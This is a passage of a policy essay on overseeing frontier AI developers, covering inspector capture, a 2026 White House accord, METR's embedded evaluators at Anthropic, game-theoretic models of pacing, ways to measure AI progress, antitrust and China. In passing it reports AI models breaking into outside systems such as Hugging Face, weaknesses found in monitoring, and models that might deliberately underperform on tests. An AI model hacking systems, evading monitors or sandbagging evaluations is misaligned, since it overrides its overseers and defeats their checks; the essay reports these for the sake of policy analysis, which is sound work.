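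Inspectors can also come to share the views of those they inspect, which economists call capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Employees told him that colleagues deferred too much to the banks, and one described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Capture can happen without bribes or the hope of a better-paid job. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks when they took turns inspecting them under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were seeking better-paid jobs, and thought they gave more weight to the local economy.

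Even an examiner who finds and reports a fault may achieve little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't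 show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It also relied on a measurable quantity with a legal limit, and AI safety doesn't yet have either.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's new term for AI in general). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control.

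| Layer | Who runs it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's staff | Monitor abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep models from entering other people's systems |
| Internal checking | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
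| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Hear from all the others and make sure that the company acts |

Outsiders run only the third layer. Mascellino's account contains no mention of a level of risk at which a company must stop, a penalty for ignoring an auditor, a duty to publish the auditor's findings, or who chooses the auditor. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

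Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the job as done. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the company already had people raising the alarm, so a second internal team would have helped only if it could bypass the executives, which is presumably the purpose of the board committee.

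The accord does give an outside auditor a fixed role, and it covers xAI and Meta, which had promised less than Anthropic. It has some value even without penalties, because a signatory that refuses to let an auditor in now has to justify going against an accord it publicly signed.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise earlier that month. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

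Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six-person METR team has company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them. However, Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

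METR can tell the public what it thinks but can't make Anthropic do anything, whereas a bank examiner has legal power over the bank but must keep most findings confidential.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back.

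The last objection is the hardest to answer, because nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep the evaluators if they became inconvenient. They have some protection, though, because expelling them would be a very public admission. The objection about numbers depends partly on method. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day for 250 days would read 150,000 in a year, or about 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched after discovering a fourth break-in by its models. The evaluators will have to rely on automated searches, as Anthropic did, and those can miss things. But an inspector may have an effect before reading anything, since preparing records for METR led Anthropic to discover that fourth break-in.

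Doubts about METR's independence make its inspections less convincing even if METR is completely honest. In the example above, an inspector who catches 80% of careless companies raises a rival's confidence from 60% to 88%. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the inspector is captured and would pass anyone, its confidence rises only to 71%, which is too low for it to risk being careful. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Funding from a source that no developer controls, as in Gujarat, would probably improve METR's credibility more than further assurances from either side.

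### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with four claims. The company's models probably don't have strong abilities to do harm unnoticed. The expected harm from faults the company knows about is low. A severe hidden fault running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and if one did exist, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

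METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, under older terms than those Anthropic had announced five days earlier. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also shared drafts and other material. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

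Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

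Earlier work by METR (2026) supports this. METR sent a researcher to spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and the researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring that current models would find very hard to exploit. Evidence about alignment is even weaker, because when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safe or has only taught it to do well on the tests.

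Evidence that a model has limited ability can be enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is low. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must have a harmful aim, be able to pursue it, and get past the safeguards. The risk is roughly the product of these three probabilities. If an inspector is confident that the probability of sufficient ability is at most 1%, the risk is at most 1%, whatever the other two probabilities are. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being able enough and the inspector knows nothing about the other two probabilities, the risk could be as high as 50%. To bring the limit back to 1%, the inspector would have to show that the probability of a harmful aim combined with failed safeguards is at most 2%. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was not nearly good enough to rule out a harmful aim.

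So the October verdict will soon be out of date. It covered models up to mid-July, including Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. In June, METR had been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities using its software tasks. Although skill at software is different from skill at evading monitors, and METR had other evidence, the verdict rests mostly on the factor that is changing fastest.

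### What closer access revealed

Two weeks later METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on much more of the company's internal information. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up the research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

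The public statement was not false, but it would have given readers a more reassuring picture than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's estimate of the risk | METR's view |
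|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Automated research, models up to Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but found the company's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, models up to mid-July | Low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, models up to mid-July | Low | Agreed, but thought the early-warning threshold might have been crossed |

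METR accepted Anthropic's estimate all four times, as a captured inspector would have. But METR also published damaging reservations, which a captured inspector would have been less likely to do, and those reservations have become more serious as the models have improved. The main test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead.

Readers can't check most of the November findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and to give its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping rivals go faster would make the race worse.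 But it means that competition limits outside inspection, most of all on the question of speed, because rivals would like to copy the details of how a company got faster.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, sees a major drawback in this kind of secrecy. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. Otherwise they can't tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, and companies can choose a lenient one, much as Countrywide changed regulators. Companies also learn about one another's safety work mainly from publications, which seldom give enough detail for others to copy it.

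### What an inspector leaves unchanged

An inspector can check whether a company meets a standard, but someone else has to decide how strict that standard should be. Cotra thinks there is hardly a standard for loss of control, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would therefore have outside groups put less effort into verifying claims and more into producing evidence, as scientists do. If Cotra is right, certifying compliance early could do harm by making a weak standard look strong.

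Inspection also doesn't reduce the rewards of moving fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. METR could measure the acceleration and publish it, but could not stop it. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord to have little effect on the speed of the race.

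In the original two-company table, even a perfect inspector would change nothing alone, because a company facing a careful rival gets 70 if it rushes and only 50 if it is careful. A penalty of more than 20 for rushing would make care the better choice, or more than 40 if the inspector caught only half the offenders. The companies would then need the inspector, because otherwise nobody could tell whom to penalize.

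## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

A company that learns from an inspector that its rival has sped up can speed up too. In Gan's model, three companies' voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because each would gain by breaking it. But a company might keep such a pledge if it expected its rivals to notice a breach and resume racing. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out when that expectation is enough to sustain a slowdown without government enforcement.

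### Running ahead of safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed AI development. No disaster can happen while the more advanced company's models stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

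Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed and that the companies discount future profits at 15% a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the results below follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The results are the value of each company's future, in years of present profit, when both companies start exactly at the safety line. "Racing" means full speed forever, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

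| Yearly risk of disaster past the safety line | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

At a 3% risk, both companies prefer racing to pacing. Their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster when they race, and that gain outweighs the danger. Pacing can't be permanent, because either company can do at least as well as it would in the race by going at full speed, whatever the other does.

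At 8%, both companies would rather hold back than race. But if a company is level with a rival that is certain to race, it gains nothing by holding back, because the rival will cross the line anyway. This is a stag hunt played over time, and its outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

At 12%, even a company whose rival always races will sometimes slow down. If it has a small lead, it can wait at the safety line until the rival catches up, and nobody is in danger meanwhile. The company values this safe period more than the lead it gives up, so always racing is no longer a stable strategy.

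For a constant risk, the two boundaries have simple formulas. Suppose full speed raises a company's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. Pacing becomes possible once the yearly risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth two companies get by racing together. Racing in every situation stops being stable above (1 − g)α, the extra growth one company gets from its own speed. In the example, the boundaries are 5% and 10%.

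A risk that counts as "low" in this model can be very high for everyone else. A 3% annual risk of disaster adds up to about 26% over ten years, and the companies would choose it because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the companies could sustain pacing more easily if they also cared about other people's losses.

Faster safety research makes models safer, and it also makes agreement easier, because a company gives up less by staying at the line when the line moves quickly. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%, and pacing would become possible at a 3% risk.

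Delay makes agreement harder. Suppose the risk is 8% and both companies' models are already ahead of safety research. The companies would pause for up to about 2.3 years to let safety research catch up. If catching up would take longer, both would do better to keep racing, because during a pause they would lose years of growth while their existing models stayed dangerous. So companies that could have agreed early may no longer want to, even if their motives haven't changed.

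### Models that a rival can't see

All this assumes that each company can see how far the other has got. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a company learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. The agreement then rests on a threat that each company will pace as long as the other appears to, but race forever once it sees a breach. But a company that cheats can race unseen until it deploys the first model it developed by racing, and by then it has a lead its rival can't close.

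The more strongly companies prefer pacing to racing, the longer a rival's progress can stay hidden without making an agreement unworkable. In the example with an 8% risk, pacing could last even if that progress stayed hidden for eight years. At 5.5%, the limit is about one year, and at 5.2% it is less than five months. When the risk is above the upper boundary, pacing remains possible however long the delay, though two companies that expect a race may still race.

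AI companies keep strong models to themselves. For example, a rival that watched only Anthropic's products would never have seen the company's unreleased "Model 2". Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay before rivals learn of such models.

Such evaluators would need to tell rivals how far a company has progressed without revealing its methods. This is hard in practice. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions in its November assessment hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

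### Waiting for the other company to stop

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that each company develops at full speed until it makes an irreversible decision to stop. In this model, the danger comes from developing new capabilities and ends once both companies have stopped, though they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. Eventually the danger of going further outweighs the profit, even for a company that assumes its rival has stopped. Either company can then stop without fear, because it knows the other will see this and have no reason to continue. The companies still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

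Slow detection can prevent rival companies from slowing down together. If news of a stop takes very long to arrive, a company that stops will fall behind its rival for a long time before the rival responds. Two companies that expect each other to keep going will then both continue until a disaster, which in the model is certain to happen eventually. With faster detection the race always ends, but each company would prefer to stop second, so both go past the safer stopping point. They overshoot it by less as detection improves.

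A lack of trust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh study two rational companies that would both like to stop immediately, but each thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With low trust, they race to disaster. With middling trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, an endless race between them becomes very unlikely, and halving the odds that a rival is a fanatic makes such a race roughly a quarter as likely.

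When companies trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make matters worse. Suppose further development carries a 10% risk of disaster a year. If news of a rival's stop takes a year to arrive, a company that continues until it hears the news accepts a risk of almost 10%. If the news takes a month, the risk is below 1%, which is a small risk to take to avoid stopping alone while a fanatical rival continues. But if each company waits for the other to stop, neither does. Once detection is almost immediate, the problem disappears, because the company that stops first has hardly any time to fall behind.

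This result concerns a very simplified race, so it would be rash to oppose an inspection scheme because of it. But it does suggest that an annual audit and a continuous monitor could differ in kind.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because the race was most dangerous when every team knew every other team's capability. But those teams chose their safety level once and could never revise it, so they couldn't reward restraint or respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies watch their rivals and respond, so one company's caution can lead another to be careful too. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so the later models are closer to their situation, though a company that expects one decisive leap in the next few months may behave more like the teams in the 2013 model.

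### What the companies have offered

Company leaders describe preferences that fit the stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

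By September Amodei had a three-step plan. Frontier companies would first accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. Amodei doesn't insist on that order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

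He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The second is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models of that period couldn't deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

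That argument has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with the result about delay. If companies wait until their models are dangerous enough to study, those models may already be well ahead of safety research, and companies would then have to give up more to pause. Whether 2023 was too early depends on whether companies could have used the time to build the institutions for a later slowdown, such as inspectors and agreed measures, which can be built without a dangerous model.

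Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands and said that pacing does not mean stopping.

OpenAI had previously allowed for a joint slowdown. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help people decide "whether the whole field should slow development", and in *Our principles* that it expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

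A company risks little by making these statements, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of it until everyone else has agreed. The statements are still useful in a stag hunt, where each company's main worry is that its rival will race regardless. A company that has publicly said it prefers a joint slowdown can't easily claim later that it never wanted one.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*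 that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on these limits.

Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits, and the word "evolving" does suggest that. A limit that moves whenever a company reaches it doesn't restrain anyone. The second principle could prevent this if someone other than the company decides when the safeguards are sufficient, but the principles don't specify who that would be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also defend competition because they think it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They evidently want rivals to keep competing within shared limits.

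### How to measure the pace

To set a shared limit on AI development, companies need to agree on what to measure. They could use computing power, scores on tests, or how well a model predicts text. Each measure misses something that a company in a race would quickly exploit.

| Measure | What an inspector would check | How progress could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for one training run | Number of operations | Better methods get more out of the same operations |
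| Share of chips used for capability research | Records of what the chips were doing | A company labels the work as something else |
| Benchmark scores | Results on shared tests | A company or its model holds back on purpose |
| Prediction loss | Accuracy on unseen text | Gains come from later stages of training |

Computing power is the easiest to count, because large training runs need large data centres. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high.

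A fixed cap on operations would therefore loosen as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every six months, then after two years a company could stay under the cap and train a model that today would need sixteen times the capped amount. A cap also does not cover what happens after the main training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their rules on the size of pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

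Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for the experiments that lead to better methods, even if the final training run is fairly small. A limit on research as a whole could therefore work even where a limit on individual training runs fails.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research to a fixed share of each company's computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share for capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI development by about a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent a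 loss of control, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Gan's model gives a less optimistic estimate, in which three companies have to cut capability research to 7.7% of their computing power to gain 12 months. The two estimates start from different assumptions, so the gap between them mostly shows how uncertain the effect of any particular cap is.

The auditor would also have to distinguish capability research from other work. Removing loopholes from training tasks makes a model both safer and more useful, and serving customers produces data that a company can train on. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can put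 their remaining chips into safety research and products, but they would count doubtful cases as capability research. This would sacrifice some safety work, but counting too little would let companies continue the race under another name.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, the abilities of the finished model. But once a model scores near 100% on a test, the test can't measure further improvement. A limit based on scores would also give companies a reason to score badly, whereas now they train for high scores because these attract customers. If a high score meant a six-month wait, a company might stop looking for the prompts and software that bring out a model's best work, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might hold back without anyone asking it to.

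OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested prediction loss in November. When a model reads text it has never seen, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the loss is low when the words that actually follow were given high probabilities. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A fall in perplexity from 8 to 6 means the model's predictions have become noticeably less uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

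Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that he admits. Perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare. A model's perplexity doesn't show whether the model can, for instance, break into a bank. Perplexity also leaves out advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low it can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable.

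Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that the later stages of training can make a model more capable without lowering its loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

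Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which a developer could surely build. The model would have poor perplexity on ordinary text but could still write software.

A limit on pretraining might even increase the danger. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan expects a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic also has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to its recent incidents. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because a limit on pretraining would suit some companies better than others. But Pachocki himself concedes the gap, and the scores support it.

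Kaplan would track loss together with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues likewise accept a perplexity limit as one part of a good scheme. Using several measures makes cheating harder, because a trick that distorts one may not affect the others. It also gives companies more to argue about when the measures conflict.

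In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both companies can see exactly where the safety line is. In reality, nobody has an equally good measure of safety, and an agreement needs one. One company might sincerely believe that its monitoring justified a stronger model, while its rival saw a breach of the agreement and started racing. Pachocki's milestone would have to be specific enough for two competitors to agree on whether either had reached it.

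### Antitrust law

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and companies that jointly delayed better products would be doing something very similar. They might defend the delay on safety grounds, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

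The engineers had restricted prices, whereas AI companies would be restricting their own research. That difference would not necessarily protect the companies from prosecution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pause would be meant to make AI safer, but the AI companies would have to persuade a court of that after agreeing to it.

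An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", a statement that a prosecutor could read as an invitation to collude.

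Companies can lobby jointly for a law that slows all of them, because American courts protect petitions to the government even when competitors make them together. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan to coordinate, although a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

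A company can also slow down without an agreement. Antitrust law generally allows a business to watch its competitors and respond, provided that it decides for itself. Pacing works this way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the companies sign no contract and each moves at the speed of safety research as long as the other does. Kaplan similarly describes Pachocki's limits as something laboratories could adopt individually. But to respond to one another, companies first need comparable figures, and settling on those figures requires the kind of meeting that worries antitrust lawyers.

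### Would the leaders be protecting themselves?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would benefit them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh mention the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

The suspicion is reasonable because pacing can be profitable. In the example with an 8% risk, a company's future is worth 10 years of profit if the companies pace themselves and 7.7 years if they race. Companies in that position would ask for a slowdown even if they cared only about money. But a slowdown would also make the public safer, so the companies' profit doesn't show that the danger is invented.

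A limit's design matters more than its motive. A requirement that costs every developer $50 million in paperwork would barely affect Google but could put a small competitor out of business. A cap on capability at first helps companies that are behind, because it stops only those that have reached it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed and catches up. After that, nobody may pull ahead, so even a newcomer with a much better idea would have to hold it back.

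A cartel normally makes money by selling less at a higher price. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would move chips from research to serving customers, who would probably get more use of existing models at lower prices. The critics would have a much stronger case if the companies proposed to limit how much AI they sold, or shared price lists while discussing safety.

### Developers who do not join

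An agreement to slow down has to include every company close to the frontier, or at least work without those that don't join. A company just behind the leaders is tempted to stay out, since it can overtake them while they slow down.

If the leading companies slow down together, the extra time they gain before a company outside the agreement catches up can't exceed their lead, though they can choose when to use it. Suppose the outsider is 12 months behind and keeps going at full speed. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up in 12 months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in 24 months, but they do 12 months of full-speed work in that time, so they still gain only 12 months.

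If the leading companies slow down, a company outside the agreement may slow down too, because it would have less to copy. If so, the calculation above is too pessimistic. The size of the error depends on how much progress such companies make on their own, which outside observers can't easily measure.

Developers outside an agreement are harder to find if training takes little computing power. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, takes Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations as bad news for most proposed international agreements. Those proposals would have inspectors watch the few data centres large enough to train a dangerous model. If modest computing power is enough, dangerous models could come from places that nobody is watching. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may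 well have used more. Even so, better training methods will keep lowering the amount of computing power that inspectors have to look for.

### China

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, so American companies can gain only about that much time by slowing down if China doesn't take part. He hopes for a year or two, so even the longest lead in his estimate would provide only the minimum he wants, unless something also slows the Chinese developers.

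Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Mowshowitz, who finds Amodei's safety standards inadequate, agrees with this part and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

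The two halves of Amodei's policy work against each other. Export controls lengthen the lead, which gives more time, but they also give the restricted government reason to doubt that its rival wants a fair agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, low trust is enough to make two rational competitors race to disaster. But a country that expects to fall further behind may be more willing to accept a limit on both sides. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies, but neither of their models includes sanctions.

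Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a year is enough, the American lead might be just long enough, and an agreement with China would be a useful addition. Lifland expects it to take far longer. Neither Amodei's essay nor Lifland's provides the evidence to settle the question, so a cautious government would want to start negotiating before it knew the answer.

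The first steps have been modest. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced measures towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show how fast either side is training its next model.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and can't enforce its agreements. The compact's announced subjects also don't include a limit on the speed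 of AI development. Disclosure and independent checks could still give the two countries some practice verifying each other's claims, which they would need before either could trust the other to slow down.

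## Can law, liability and money change the incentive to cut corners?

A national government can impose rules on its own companies and any others that want to sell to its citizens, whereas companies could ignore a G20 compact. Governments can also change how much a company gains by hurrying. In the original two-company table, a hasty company expects 20 more than a careful one if its rival is careful, and 40 more if its rival is hasty. Governments have several ways to remove that advantage.

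| Instrument | What it changes in a company's calculation | Who enforces it | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standard | Removes the hasty option for every company at once | A regulator | The technology changes faster than the rule |
| Fine | Lowers the payoff from haste | A regulator or attorney general | The fine is too small, or nobody catches the offender |
| Liability | Makes the company pay for harm to outsiders | Courts, after the harm | A company can't pay more than it owns |
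| Tax credit or subsidy | Lowers the cost of care | The tax authority | Companies relabel ordinary work as safety |
| Windfall clause | Shrinks the prize for winning | Courts, after somebody has won | The winner may be too powerful to hold to its promise |

A fine deters a company from rushing only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from rushing. If that gain is 40 and the regulator catches one rushing company in four, the fine has to exceed 160.

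### What frontier developers must already do

The European Union's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer built them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and it gives developers of such models extra duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. In the United States, the rules in force come from individual states.

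| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
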